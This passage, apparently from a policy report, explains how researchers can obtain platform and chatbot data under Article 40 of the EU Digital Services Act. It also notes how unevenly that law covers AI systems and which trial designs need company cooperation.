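Companies hold most of the data needed for a full study of spread. Platforms have records of who saw a post, and AI companies have records of what people asked and which pages a chatbot retrieved. Outside researchers had better access before Twitter stopped offering its data for free in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts, in 2024.

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers some legal rights to data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must let qualifying researchers use data that is already public on their services. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for internal data, such as exposure figures and the results of past A/B tests. A national regulator must approve each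 application. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and study a systemic risk in the EU, which can include disinformation.

Companies do not always comply. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The rules also cover AI systems unevenly. Google Search is a designated service, so a request about its AI summaries has a clear legal basis. A separate chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it or its search function, even if it has passed the user threshold for designation. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above that threshold.

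The law gives researchers access to records, which they can use to count exposures or check what a platform found in its own tests, but it doesn't let them make a company randomise anything. The fact-check trial avoids this problem because the fact-checkers do the randomising, and the researchers can gather the main outcomes from public posts and ordinary chatbot answers. A trial of friction or source labels inside a chatbot would need the company's cooperation.
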